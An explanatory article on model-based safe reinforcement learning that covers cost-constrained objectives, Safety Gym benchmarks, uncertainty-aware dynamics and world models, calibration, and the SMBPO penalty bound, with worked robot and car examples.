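# Model-based safe reinforcement learning: predicting and penalising unsafe outcomes before they happen

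## How an agent can avoid harm by predicting it

Model-based safe reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, to do a task well without causing harm along the way. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored best. Some of those trials will be dangerous. A model-based method adds a learned predictor of how the world responds to actions, so the agent can learn from a predicted crash instead of a real one. The predictor can also replace much of the slow and expensive practice in the real world. But an inaccurate predictor may predict a clear path where there is a wall, so the recurring question in this field is when needing less real data justifies that risk.

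Most reinforcement learning so far has taken place in simulators, where a crash does no harm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei predicted in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this would change, because some settings, especially those involving people, are too hard to simulate well and agents will have to learn in the real world. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrated the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

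### A robot, a goal and some obstacles

One example is a small robot with two driven wheels that has to reach a marked spot on a floor without hitting anything. Its state at any moment is its position, heading and speed, together with the locations of the goal and the obstacles. Its action is a pair of numbers, one for the force on each wheel. After each action the robot is in a new state and receives a reward, a number that is positive when it has moved closer to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting that network.

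Rewards arrive over many steps, and the algorithm usually adds them up as $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now. The value function $V(s)$ is the total the robot can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. The Q function $Q(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. Many algorithms learn by correcting these estimates. After a real step from $s$ to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, they move $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $r + \gamma V(s')$.

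Model-free methods learn only from real steps and have no predictor of the next state, which makes safety difficult. A robot's estimate of how good it is to drive at full speed towards a pillar half a metre away falls only after doing so has led to something bad. Ray and colleagues write that model-free learners that keep no memory of past steps "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". A replay buffer, which stores old steps so that the algorithm can learn from them again, prevents many repeat crashes but not the first.

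In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) base their case for models on the observation that an engineer can usually write down which states count as violations, such as a robot colliding with something or a car driving on the wrong side of the road. A model-free algorithm typically can't use that list until it has reached some of those states.

A dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, supplies the missing link. The robot can learn how its wheels grip and how long it takes to stop from uneventful driving. Combine that with the written rule that touching a pillar is unsafe, and the algorithm can foresee a collision of a kind that has never occurred. It need not look far ahead, either. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian, where the driver has to look ahead only as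 far as the time the car needs to stop. (If the car is already too close and too fast, braking no longer helps; such a state is irrecoverable.)

The argument for predicting harm is strongest when someone has written down the rule for what counts as unsafe. Some systems also learn to predict the danger signal from data. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes one that learns from camera images as well as from simpler sensor readings. Learning a danger signal requires examples of danger, so the model reduces the number of real violations but cannot be expected to prevent the early ones.

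### Keeping cost apart from reward

A simple way to discourage collisions is to subtract points for them, but according to Ray and colleagues, nobody can work out the right number of points before running the algorithm. A robot learns to cut through obstacles if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing and sit still if it is too large. They also object that a fixed trade-off between reward and harm does not enforce the safety requirement during training, even if the final policy is safe.

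The standard alternative is to record harm as a second number, the cost, and to cap it. This gives the constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_t\Big] \le b$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen under that policy, and $b$ is the cost budget, set by a human. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Ray and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ and sum over a fixed number of steps, which makes the budget easier to interpret. If each unsafe step costs 1, a budget of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

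A policy reported to "satisfy the constraint" only has to keep its average cost at or below 25 per episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a robot that spends 25 steps of every episode in a danger zone keeps to the budget, and so does one that avoids the zone for 39 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth inside it. Some stricter versions of the problem cap the probability that total cost passes a limit, or the average cost of the worst few per cent of outcomes. A budget of zero would also rule out both robots, but Huang and colleagues report that as the budget nears zero, existing methods often either exceed it or keep to it and fail at the task. Some researchers, including Thomas and colleagues, drop the budget and aim for a policy that never enters an unsafe state.

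A more basic objection is that somebody has to write the cost function, and the agent will be unsafe wherever that function has a gap. On this view, constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that any technique for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They conjecture that costs will carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since "do not strike a person" applies whatever the robot is building. That seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't remove the main problem, because every method in this field protects only against harms that someone has included in the cost or the list of unsafe states.

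Huang and colleagues restate the same problem using a learned model, with each next state drawn from the model instead of the world. The constraint then applies to predicted cost, a change that the notation partly obscures. The algorithm keeps predicted cost within the budget, but whether real cost also stays within it depends on the model's accuracy.

Imagined rollouts, the sequences of states and actions that the model generates, are also short. SafeDreamer trains its policy on rollouts of 15 steps, while an episode can last 1,000. To cover the rest, the algorithm learns a cost critic $V_c(s)$, which does for cost what the value function does for reward: it estimates the cost still to come from state $s$. In its simplest form the estimated cost of a rollout of $H$ steps is

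$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t} c_t + \gamma^{H} V_c(s_H).$$

If the robot does no harm in its next 15 predicted steps but ends them rolling fast into a crowded corner, the first term, which covers those steps, is zero, and the second, the critic's estimate of what follows, should be large. SafeDreamer combines several such estimates, each switching from the model's predictions to the critic's estimate at a different step, so that the result depends less on any one of them.

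### The loop, and three things to do with a rollout

Most of these methods share one cycle. In the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues it runs as follows.

1. The robot drives for one episode under its current policy, and the algorithm stores every step.
2. The algorithm refits the dynamics model to all the data so far.
3. It picks states from the store and imagines what would follow from each. The policy chooses the actions and the model supplies the next states, for 10 steps in their experiments.
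4. It updates the Q function and the policy on real and imagined steps together, then returns to the first step with a better policy.

Each rollout starts from a state the robot has actually visited and stops soon after, which limits how far prediction errors can build up. The cycle does not protect the robot at the outset, because Thomas and colleagues collect the first batch of data with a random policy, before there is a model to predict unsafe outcomes.

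In this cycle the rollouts train a policy, which Huang and colleagues call background planning. After training, the robot only has to run the network, so it can act quickly. Errors in the model can still affect the policy, however. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that such a policy can keep the biases it picked up from imagined experience even when it no longer uses the model.

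An agent can also use rollouts to choose its next action. Before each move, a planner simulates many action sequences from the current state and compares their predicted rewards and costs. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state it reaches. Planning before every move is slow, so Huang and colleagues built a background version of SafeDreamer for settings that need a quick response.

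An agent can also use its model to check actions proposed by a separate policy. If a robot's policy proposes driving at full speed, for example, a safety filter uses the model to simulate what would happen and brakes if it predicts a collision. The policy can be of any kind, even one trained without regard to safety, because the filter only has to evaluate the proposed action. If the model is wrong, the filter may allow a dangerous action or block so many harmless ones that the robot never reaches its destination.

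### From Dyna to world models

The cycle is older than deep learning. In 1990 Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, which applies one learning rule alternately to real steps and to steps imagined with a learned model. He tested it in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid. Halfway through the second trip, a version with no imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal. A version with 100 imagined steps for each real one had by then learned moves for a large part of the maze, and by the end of that trip these extended almost back to the start. It generally found the best path by the fourth trip. The experiment showed that imagined steps can reduce the real data needed, but it did not address safety.

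The maze was small enough for Dyna to store its model as a table. In *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*, Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to simulated robots with continuous movements, under the name "imagination rollouts". They found it extremely effective with a perfect model and far worse with an imperfect one. To reduce this problem, they used simple linear models, refitted repeatedly to the latest data, and kept the rollouts short and close to real states. They also found that training the learner on good trajectories from a planner helped very little, because it must also experience bad actions to learn which actions are better. This is a strong safety argument for imagination rollouts, because the learner can try bad actions in the model without causing real harm.

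Later work focused on improving the model itself. According to Wang and colleagues, probabilistic ensembles came next, which are sets of models whose predictions include a measure of uncertainty. World models followed. They predict in a compressed internal state, which made it practical to learn from camera images. PlaNet used a world model to plan, Dreamer used one to train a policy on imagined sequences, and DayDreamer applied the approach to physical robots. Wang and colleagues add that this history alone does not establish any gain in safety. Compression also introduces a risk, because two situations that look the same for predicting reward can differ in a detail that determines whether an action is safe.

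### Where researchers test these methods

Much of the evidence comes from two related sets of simulated tasks. Ray and colleagues released the first, Safety Gym. It has three robots: Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and is much harder to control. Each robot can be set to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of places. The robot senses its surroundings through a simplified lidar, a ring of readings that give the direction and distance of nearby objects.

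The robot has several kinds of things to avoid. Hazards are circles on the floor that it can drive through but should not enter. Vases are light objects that it should neither touch nor move, pillars are fixed and solid, and gremlins move about. In the button task, the robot should also avoid pressing the wrong button. Level 0 of each task has no dangers, level 1 has some and level 2 is crowded with them. The documentation page *Task Example* describes the goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, the newer of the two sets. Level 1 has 8 hazards and one vase that the robot may hit freely, and level 2 has 10 hazards and 10 vases, all of which it should avoid. The layout changes at random with every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route.

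The cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget in the original experiments is 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues also recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, because it includes the harm done while learning. An agent that averages exactly the budget throughout training has a cost rate of 0.025. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps, so a run at that rate could still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. The most concrete argument for learning in imagination is that a method needing only a tenth of the real steps, at the same cost rate, would avoid nine tenths of those unsafe steps.

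In 2019, the model-free methods gave up much of their reward to become safer. Across the 18 tasks that contain dangers, adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a widely used algorithm, cut both the cost rate and the reward to about a quarter of plain PPO's. The multiplier sets the weight of the penalty on cost, and it rises while the policy exceeds its cost limit.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the set on supported software and enlarged it. It added a racing car and a four-legged Ant, tasks in which the robot must circle inside boundaries or run within a speed limit, and versions with several agents or with only camera images as input. It kept the cost budget of 25. On the level 1 goal task with the Car, which is nearly the running example, unconstrained PPO averaged a cost of 58.9 per episode. Adding a Lagrange multiplier reduced the cost to 9.8 but also cut the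 reward by more than half. With the simpler Point robot, the same method ended at 37.6, over budget.

These tasks are popular because they take little compute and make methods easy to compare, but the dangers in them are mild. A robot that crosses a hazard carries on undamaged and incurs a cost for each step it spends inside. The tasks are also narrow. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) criticise existing three-dimensional benchmarks for agents that learn from images because they contain only simple navigation. A low cost in Safety-Gymnasium is decent evidence that a method can trade speed for caution when mistakes are frequent and do little harm, but much weaker evidence about settings where the agent cannot recover from its first mistake.

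## Learning a model that predicts danger and shows where it is unsure

An agent that cannot recover from its first mistake needs a model that can predict that mistake. No learned model predicts everything well, so the model should also estimate how far off each prediction might be. Researchers mostly use Gaussian processes, ensembles of neural networks, or recurrent world models trained on camera images. Choosing between them is difficult because the models that can handle the most complex inputs estimate their own uncertainty least reliably.

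### Three kinds of model

A Gaussian process predicts by similarity. An engineer supplies a prior guess $\mu$ at the dynamics and a kernel $k(z,z')$, a function that scores how alike two inputs are, where an input $z$ is a state together with an action. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting mean and variance for one coordinate of the next state, after $n$ episodes of data:

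$$\mu_n(z) = \mu(z) + \mathbf{k}(z)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y}-\mu(\mathbf{Z})\big)$$

$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}(z)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z)$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(z)$ holds the similarity of the new input to each stored input in $\mathbf{Z}$, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the similarities among the stored inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ holds the observed outcomes, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise variance. The mean is the prior guess plus a correction based on the guess's errors in similar situations. The variance depends only on where the data lie, since $\mathbf{y}$ does not appear in it. Suppose the robot has taken a single step, with $k(z,z)=1$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.01$. The variance is then about 0.01 for the same action in the same state, about 0.75 for an input with similarity 0.5 to that step, and 1 for an unrelated input.

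A Gaussian process needs little training because its predictions can be calculated directly from the data. Engineers usually tune only the kernel's few parameters, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable.

The main attraction of Gaussian processes is a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie within $\beta_n\sigma_n(z)$ of the mean for every input and after every episode. The guarantee holds if the noise is Gaussian and the engineer knows a bound $B$ on how far the true dynamics can differ from the prior guess. The factor $\beta_n$ grows with $B$, so setting $B$ too low makes the ranges too narrow and invalidates the guarantee. Exact fitting also becomes slow as data accumulates, because the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ has a row for every stored step and the computation grows with roughly the cube of the number of rows. Vignola and colleagues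 used Gaussian processes for two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. For a real remote-controlled race car, with 45 numbers to observe and 60 decisions a second, they used an ensemble of neural networks.

Neural networks cope with far more data. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), each network in the ensemble outputs a mean $\mu_m(s,a)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(s,a)$ for every coordinate of the next state. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains such networks by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one coordinate and one observed outcome $s'$ is, up to a constant,

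$$\frac{(s'-\mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_m^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma_m^2.$$

A large variance shrinks the penalty for a wrong prediction, but the second term penalises large variances everywhere, so a network does best when its variance matches the size of its errors. The members start from different random weights. They converge on the same predictions where data are plentiful, but tend to diverge elsewhere because there is little data to constrain them. The method is simple and handles many sensors, but it is a heuristic. *Learning Barrier Certificates* describes how to learn a provably well-calibrated model as an open question, especially once the robot meets situations unlike its data.

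Camera images call for a recurrent latent world model. In SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues built, an encoder compresses each image $o_t$ into a code $z_t$. A recurrent network carries a memory $h_t$ of earlier images and predicts the code as $\hat z_t$. Decoders then reconstruct the image, the reward and the cost from $s_t=(h_t,z_t)$. The training loss, summed over time steps, is

$$0.1\,\mathrm{KL}[z_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)]+0.5\,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t]-\ln p(o_t|s_t)-\ln p(r_t|s_t)-\ln p(c_t|s_t).$$

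KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and sg marks the one that training holds fixed. The term with weight 0.1 therefore makes the codes easier to predict, while the term with weight 0.5 improves the predictions. The last three terms penalise poor reconstruction of the image, the reward and the cost.

Such a model can simulate thousands of futures without generating images, and its memory can retain an obstacle that has left the camera's view. However, it is hard to check whether the code has kept the details that matter for safety. Wang and colleagues warn that models trained to predict only reward and value may omit these details entirely. The SafeDreamer experiments also suggest that details that look irrelevant to the task can matter for safety. When Huang and colleagues removed the image-reconstruction term, the agent's cost did not fall, and a larger code was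 associated with a larger reduction in cost.

A single latent model also has no built-in measure of what it has not yet learned. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds one by training a separate ensemble to predict the next latent state. Engineers therefore often combine latent models with ensembles.

### Random noise and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is noisy or because the model has too little data. Only the uncertainty that comes from lack of data, epistemic uncertainty, shrinks as the robot collects more. For an ensemble of $M$ members with average prediction $\bar\mu$, the total variance splits into two parts:

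$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2\;+\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The left-hand sum is the noise the members predict. The right-hand sum is their disagreement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members predict how many centimetres from a pillar the robot will stop, and the safety rule requires at least 15.

| Situation | Five predictions (cm) | Average (cm) | Noise variance | Disagreement | Total standard deviation (cm) |
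|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar floor | 29, 30, 30, 31, 30 | 30 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Unvisited corner | 10, 22, 30, 38, 50 | 30 | 4 | 185.6 | 13.8 |
| Familiar but slippery floor | 29, 30, 30, 31, 30 | 30 | 185 | 0.4 | 13.6 |

The average is 30 in all three cases, so a planner that uses only the average treats them alike, even though one ensemble member predicts a violation in the unvisited corner. Vignola and colleagues tested enforcing the safety constraint on the average model alone. The agent violated the constraint in both simulated tasks, and the race car had higher collision costs during training than when they enforced the constraint across the ensemble.

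The corner and the slippery floor have almost the same total uncertainty but need different responses. A few careful visits would resolve the uncertainty in the corner. More data won't help on the slippery floor, so the robot should leave more room there. For this reason, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* criticises the common practice of measuring the variance of ensemble predictions without separating the two sources of uncertainty. Many methods then add the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost, which gives poorly known regions a higher cost.

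Disagreement can miss errors, however, because members trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) cites a finding that, over a long imagined rollout, the states predicted by recurrent latent models drift towards regions of the latent space that the training data cover well. The members agree there, so disagreement shrinks even as the rollout moves further from what would really happen. A planner may then mistake a confident but wrong prediction for a safe future. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead compares the latent state the model predicted with the one it infers from the next real observation, which measures real error but only after the robot has acted.

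### Testing whether the stated uncertainty is right

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define this for a continuous next state $S'$ as

$$P\big(S'\le F^{-1}_{S,A}(p)\big)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $F^{-1}_{S,A}(p)$ is the value below which the model places a share $p$ of its probability. If the model gives a 10% chance that the robot will stop within 20 cm of the pillar, then across all such predictions this should happen one time in ten.

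To test a model's calibration, an engineer holds out some real transitions from training and computes $F(s')$ for each one, the predicted probability of an outcome at or below the real one. Then, for each of several levels $p_j$, the engineer finds the fraction $\hat p_j$ of these transitions with $F(s')\le p_j$. A plot of $\hat p_j$ against $p_j$ is called the reliability curve, and for a calibrated model it follows the diagonal. The calibration loss $\sum_j(\hat p_j-p_j)^2$ sums the squared gaps between the curve and the diagonal.

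If a model is tested on 1,000 held-out transitions at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 200, 500 and 800 outcomes fall below the corresponding predicted quantiles, the loss is $0.1^2+0+0.1^2=0.02$. This model is overconfident because the range between its 10% and 90% quantiles should contain 80% of outcomes but contains only 60%. If the outcome is distance from a pillar, the robot ends up closer to it than the 10% quantile twice as often as the model predicts.

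Malik and colleagues correct such a model without retraining it. They use held-out data to fit a small function $R$ that maps each stated level to the observed frequency. In the example $R(0.9)=0.8$, so an engineer who wants a true 90% limit has to use a higher stated level. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, their calibrated agent matched the reward of the best earlier method with half the data, but they did not measure violations.

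A calibrated model is not necessarily useful. If 1% of steps end in a collision, a model that assigns every step a 1% chance of collision is perfectly calibrated but no help in steering. A useful model must also be sharp, meaning its probabilities are close to 0 or 1 when the outcome is predictable. Good average calibration can also hide local errors, since a model may be too cautious on open floor and overconfident beside pillars. Engineers can check for this by testing calibration separately on transitions near hazards.

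A harder problem is that the held-out transitions come from places the robot has already been. As its policy improves, the robot reaches new places, and the test provides no evidence about those. The Gaussian-process guarantee does cover them, but it requires assuming $B$. The literature is divided on ensembles. *UNIQ* (2026) describes them as well calibrated and their spread as a reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs, but also rescales that spread because its size varies from task to task. This suggests that disagreement is decent at ranking situations from familiar to strange, but that its size means little until someone has checked it against real errors.

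### From predicted states to predicted danger

After predicting the next state, a safe agent also has to determine whether that state is dangerous. When the state consists of readable quantities, such as the distance to a pillar, a program can apply the written rule directly. Similarly, in tasks with simple sensor readings, SafeDreamer reconstructs the predicted readings and computes the cost from them. Camera images don't give distances directly, so a network has to learn the cost from labelled examples.

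A learned cost predictor always has some error, and even small errors matter. Huang and colleagues could set the cost budget to zero when they computed cost from the readings. With the learned predictor, they set it to 2 because the predictor can output a small positive cost even in a completely safe state, and the planner might reject every plan if the budget were zero.

The larger difficulty is that violations are rare. If 1% of steps are costly, a predictor that always outputs "safe" is 99% accurate but misses every violation. SafeDreamer trains on batches of 1,024 steps (64 sequences of 16), so at that rate a batch would contain about ten costly steps. The shortage gets worse as the agent improves, because a safer agent produces fewer new violations to learn from.

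The usual remedy is to give the costly steps more weight in the loss. For a step with true label $c$ (1 if costly, 0 if not) and predicted probability $\hat p$, the weighted loss is

$$-w\,c\ln\hat p-(1-c)\ln(1-\hat p).$$

If the true risk in a situation is $q$, the output that minimises this loss is $\hat p = wq/(wq+1-q)$, which equals $q$ when $w=1$. A network that cannot yet tell situations apart, facing an overall risk of 1%, will output 1% with no weighting, about 9% with $w=10$, and 50% with $w=99$. At 50%, one violation adds as much to the loss as 99 safe steps, so training strongly pushes the network to learn what distinguishes them. However, the weighted outputs are no longer probabilities. With $w=99$, a situation with a true risk of 10% gets an output of about 92%. An algorithm that adds up these outputs and compares the sum with a safety budget will make the agent far too cautious,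 unless someone first recalibrates the predictor on unweighted data.

The evidence from SafeDreamer is encouraging but limited. Huang and colleagues varied the weight on unsafe steps in two navigation tasks, training for 1 million steps in the easier one and 2 million in the more crowded one. The weight changed how the agent's cost converged, and a higher weight "might aid" its reduction, so they advise tuning it for each environment. They suspect class imbalance is the reason for the effect, but they measured the agent's cost and not how many violations the predictor caught, so this remains a hypothesis.

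Designers also have to decide where safety labels enter training. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three options: training a classifier on the encodings of a finished world model, including the labels in the world model's own loss (as in SafeDreamer), and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. The choice affects how well the encoder separates safe scenes from unsafe ones. If a safe and an unsafe scene have nearly the same encoding, a filter strict enough to reject the unsafe scene will also reject the safe one.

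### Labels from human judgement

People can sometimes recognise unsafe behaviour even when nobody can write down a rule for it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, collect labels from such people inside a learned simulator. They tested their four-step method, DROPJ, on a car-racing game in which driving onto the grass counts as unsafe.

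1. A world model learns from 600 recorded episodes of human driving, without any rewards.
2. A person drives inside the learned simulator for about five minutes, and deliberately visits unsafe states as well as safe ones.
3. The person watches pairs of short clips from those drives and answers whether each is safe. If both are, the person also picks the better one.
4. A reward model learns from the answers, and a planner uses it together with the world model to drive the car.

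The safety answers act as justifications for the preference. If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the better one gets 0.75, and if both are unsafe, each gets 0.5. The reward model turns the difference $\Delta$ between the two clips' predicted rewards into a probability of preference, $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and training moves that probability towards the label. A label of 0.75 corresponds to a $\Delta$ of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. No finite $\Delta$ gives a probability of 1, so training keeps pushing the predicted rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

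With 500 answers, the car spent significantly fewer steps on the grass than a car trained on preferences alone, but it earned a significantly lower return because it slowed down for bends. Giving justifications added little work, since the whole set took about 66 minutes with them and 62 without. All the training happened in the simulator, so the agent committed no real violations while learning, whereas a model-free agent trained in the real game drove roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the recorded episodes included some deliberately unsafe driving. For a physical robot, somebody would have to collect such examples under controlled conditions or find them in old accident data.

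Wrong answers about style, rather than safety, do limited harm. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the car still stayed almost entirely off the grass, but the method broke down when more than 15% of the safety-critical answers were wrong. Two people who labelled the same 600 pairs disagreed on only about 2% of the safety-critical pairs that both answered, so the human error rate may be tolerable. But both skipped 172 pairs, some because the simulator had produced impossible images, and those gaps fall where the world model is least accurate.

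DROPJ also puts safety back into a single reward, which Ray and colleagues objected to. For example, in a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, reducing the weight on car crashes from 1 to 0.98 led to more crashes, as expected, but also to more potholes hit, because the crashes knocked the car into them.

### Hazards the sensors miss

Better labels cannot help a policy whose sensors never detect the hazard, such as a pillar outside the camera's view. A simulator records where everything is, and *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the Huang who led SafeDreamer) uses this information during training. The simulator's extra readings depend on the task. For a quadrotor, they include the relative positions of the hazards and the goal, the robot's velocity, acceleration and orientation, and its last three actions.

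PIGDreamer extends SafeDreamer's approach with a second world model. One model learns from 64-by-64-pixel camera images and the other from the extra readings. An alignment loss pulls the camera model's internal state towards a richer one computed from both sources, so the camera model learns to infer what it can from the images about things it cannot observe directly. The cost and reward predictors and the critics also receive the extra information, which makes their estimates for imagined behaviour more accurate. The policy receives only the camera model's state. During training, both models roll forward together through the same 15 imagined steps. Afterwards, the robot keeps only the camera model and the policy.

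A theorem is meant to show that an agent without the extra information underestimates future cost. It is less convincing for cost than for reward because the proof compares the highest totals attainable with and without full knowledge of the state, and a policy that is trying to avoid harm would not incur the highest attainable cost.

The experiments show a clear gain in performance and a less clear one in safety. On three tasks from the Guard benchmark, average reward rose from 4.52 for SafeDreamer to 10.68 for PIGDreamer, an increase of 136%, though training took 28% longer. Average cost also rose, from 4.24 to 4.59. Most of the extra reward came from one task, in which a four-legged robot walks to a goal among eight hazards. Reward on that task rose from 2.54 to 14.18 at almost the same cost, which is a useful gain in capability but does not make the robot safer.

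The published figures for Safety-Gymnasium are hard to reconcile. In one comparison, PIGDreamer averages a cost of 6.0 over four tasks, while model-free methods average 25 to 39. But the model-free methods had a cost budget of 25, whereas PIGDreamer had a budget of 2 and exceeded it. Another comparison in the same paper lists PIGDreamer's costs on those four tasks as between 0.9 and 2.0.

In an ablation without the alignment loss, PIGDreamer did only marginally better than a version with no extra information, so most of the gain comes from training the camera model to infer what it cannot observe. But on PointButton1, where the hazards include moving objects, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer, and it still did not improve when Huang and colleagues gave the agent direct access to the extra readings.

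## Setting a penalty large enough that unsafe paths never pay

Predicting a collision makes a robot safer only if the prediction changes what the robot does. A simple way to achieve this is to apply a fixed penalty to every predicted violation. Ray and colleagues objected to fixed penalties because nobody can work out the right size before running the algorithm. At NeurIPS 2021, Thomas and colleagues presented Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), which works out the size beforehand for problems where harm soon follows the mistake that causes it. SMBPO adds a penalty, and a formula for its size, to their cycle of driving, refitting and imagining.

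### Irrecoverable states

Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if the engineer's rule does not count it as a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. States that are neither violations nor irrecoverable are safe, and a safe action is one that leads to a safe state. The engineer doesn't have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing the dynamics. However, the method assumes that there is some number $H^*$ such that a violation always follows within $H^*$ steps of an irrecoverable state, whatever the agent does.

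A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² needs $20/8=2.5$ seconds and $20^2/(2\times 8)=25$ metres to stop. If the algorithm works in steps of 0.1 seconds, stopping takes 25 steps. If a pedestrian is standing 24 metres ahead, the state is already irrecoverable. Full braking only delays the collision, which happens after 2 seconds at 4 m/s. If 20 m/s is the car's top speed, every irrecoverable state of this kind leads to a collision within 25 steps, so $H^*=25$.

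A planner that looks only 10 steps ahead detects this danger too late. At full speed the car covers 20 metres in 10 steps, so from 24 metres away no imagined rollout contains a collision. A collision first appears in the rollouts at 20 metres, and if the car brakes then, it still hits the pedestrian at about 9 m/s.

SMBPO can partly compensate for short rollouts because its Q function can carry a penalty back over more steps than a single rollout covers. Rollouts that start 15 metres from the pedestrian at full speed end in collisions, so the Q function learns to assign that state a low value. A rollout from 30 metres can then end in a low-value state even though it contains no collision. But rollouts start from states the car has actually visited, so this works reliably only if some of those states were within ten steps of a collision. Thomas and colleagues recommend a rollout length $H$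 greater than $H^*$, but note that the model's errors have more steps to build up in longer rollouts.

The assumption excludes disasters that unfold slowly. For example, a drone that has flown too far out to sea to return on its remaining battery is already in an irrecoverable state, perhaps ten minutes before it falls.

### How large the penalty must be

SMBPO treats a violation as absorbing. In the modified problem, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step, so the state is worth

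$$-C(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=-\frac{C}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an endless penalty of $C$ per step adds up to $100C$, so even a small $C$ has a large effect. The endless penalty exists only in the calculation. If the episode simply ended with no further reward, the agent could learn to crash early in tasks where every step has a negative reward, because crashing would stop the losses.

To find a sufficient $C$, Thomas and colleagues compare the best conceivable result of an unsafe action with the worst conceivable result of a safe one. An unsafe action can earn at most the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, and $-C$ for ever after:

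$$\frac{1-\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max}\;-\;\frac{\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}\,C.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever, and even with the minimum reward at every step it collects $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The unsafe total has to be the smaller of the two. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and rearranging gives

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this reduces to $C>1/\gamma^{H^*}-1$.

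| Steps to violation, $H^*$ | Smallest sufficient $C$, $\gamma=0.99$ | Smallest sufficient $C$, $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 1.87 |
| 25 | 0.286 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 1.73 | about 37,600 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | about $6\times10^{45}$ |

For the car, $H^*=25$, so $C$ must exceed 0.286. At that value, 25 steps of maximum reward are worth 22.2 points, and the endless penalty that follows, discounted by 25 steps, is worth −22.2. The total is zero, the same as driving safely forever with no reward, so any larger $C$ makes reckless driving strictly worse than safe driving. For the drone, ten minutes is 6,000 steps, so $C$ would have to exceed $10^{26}$.

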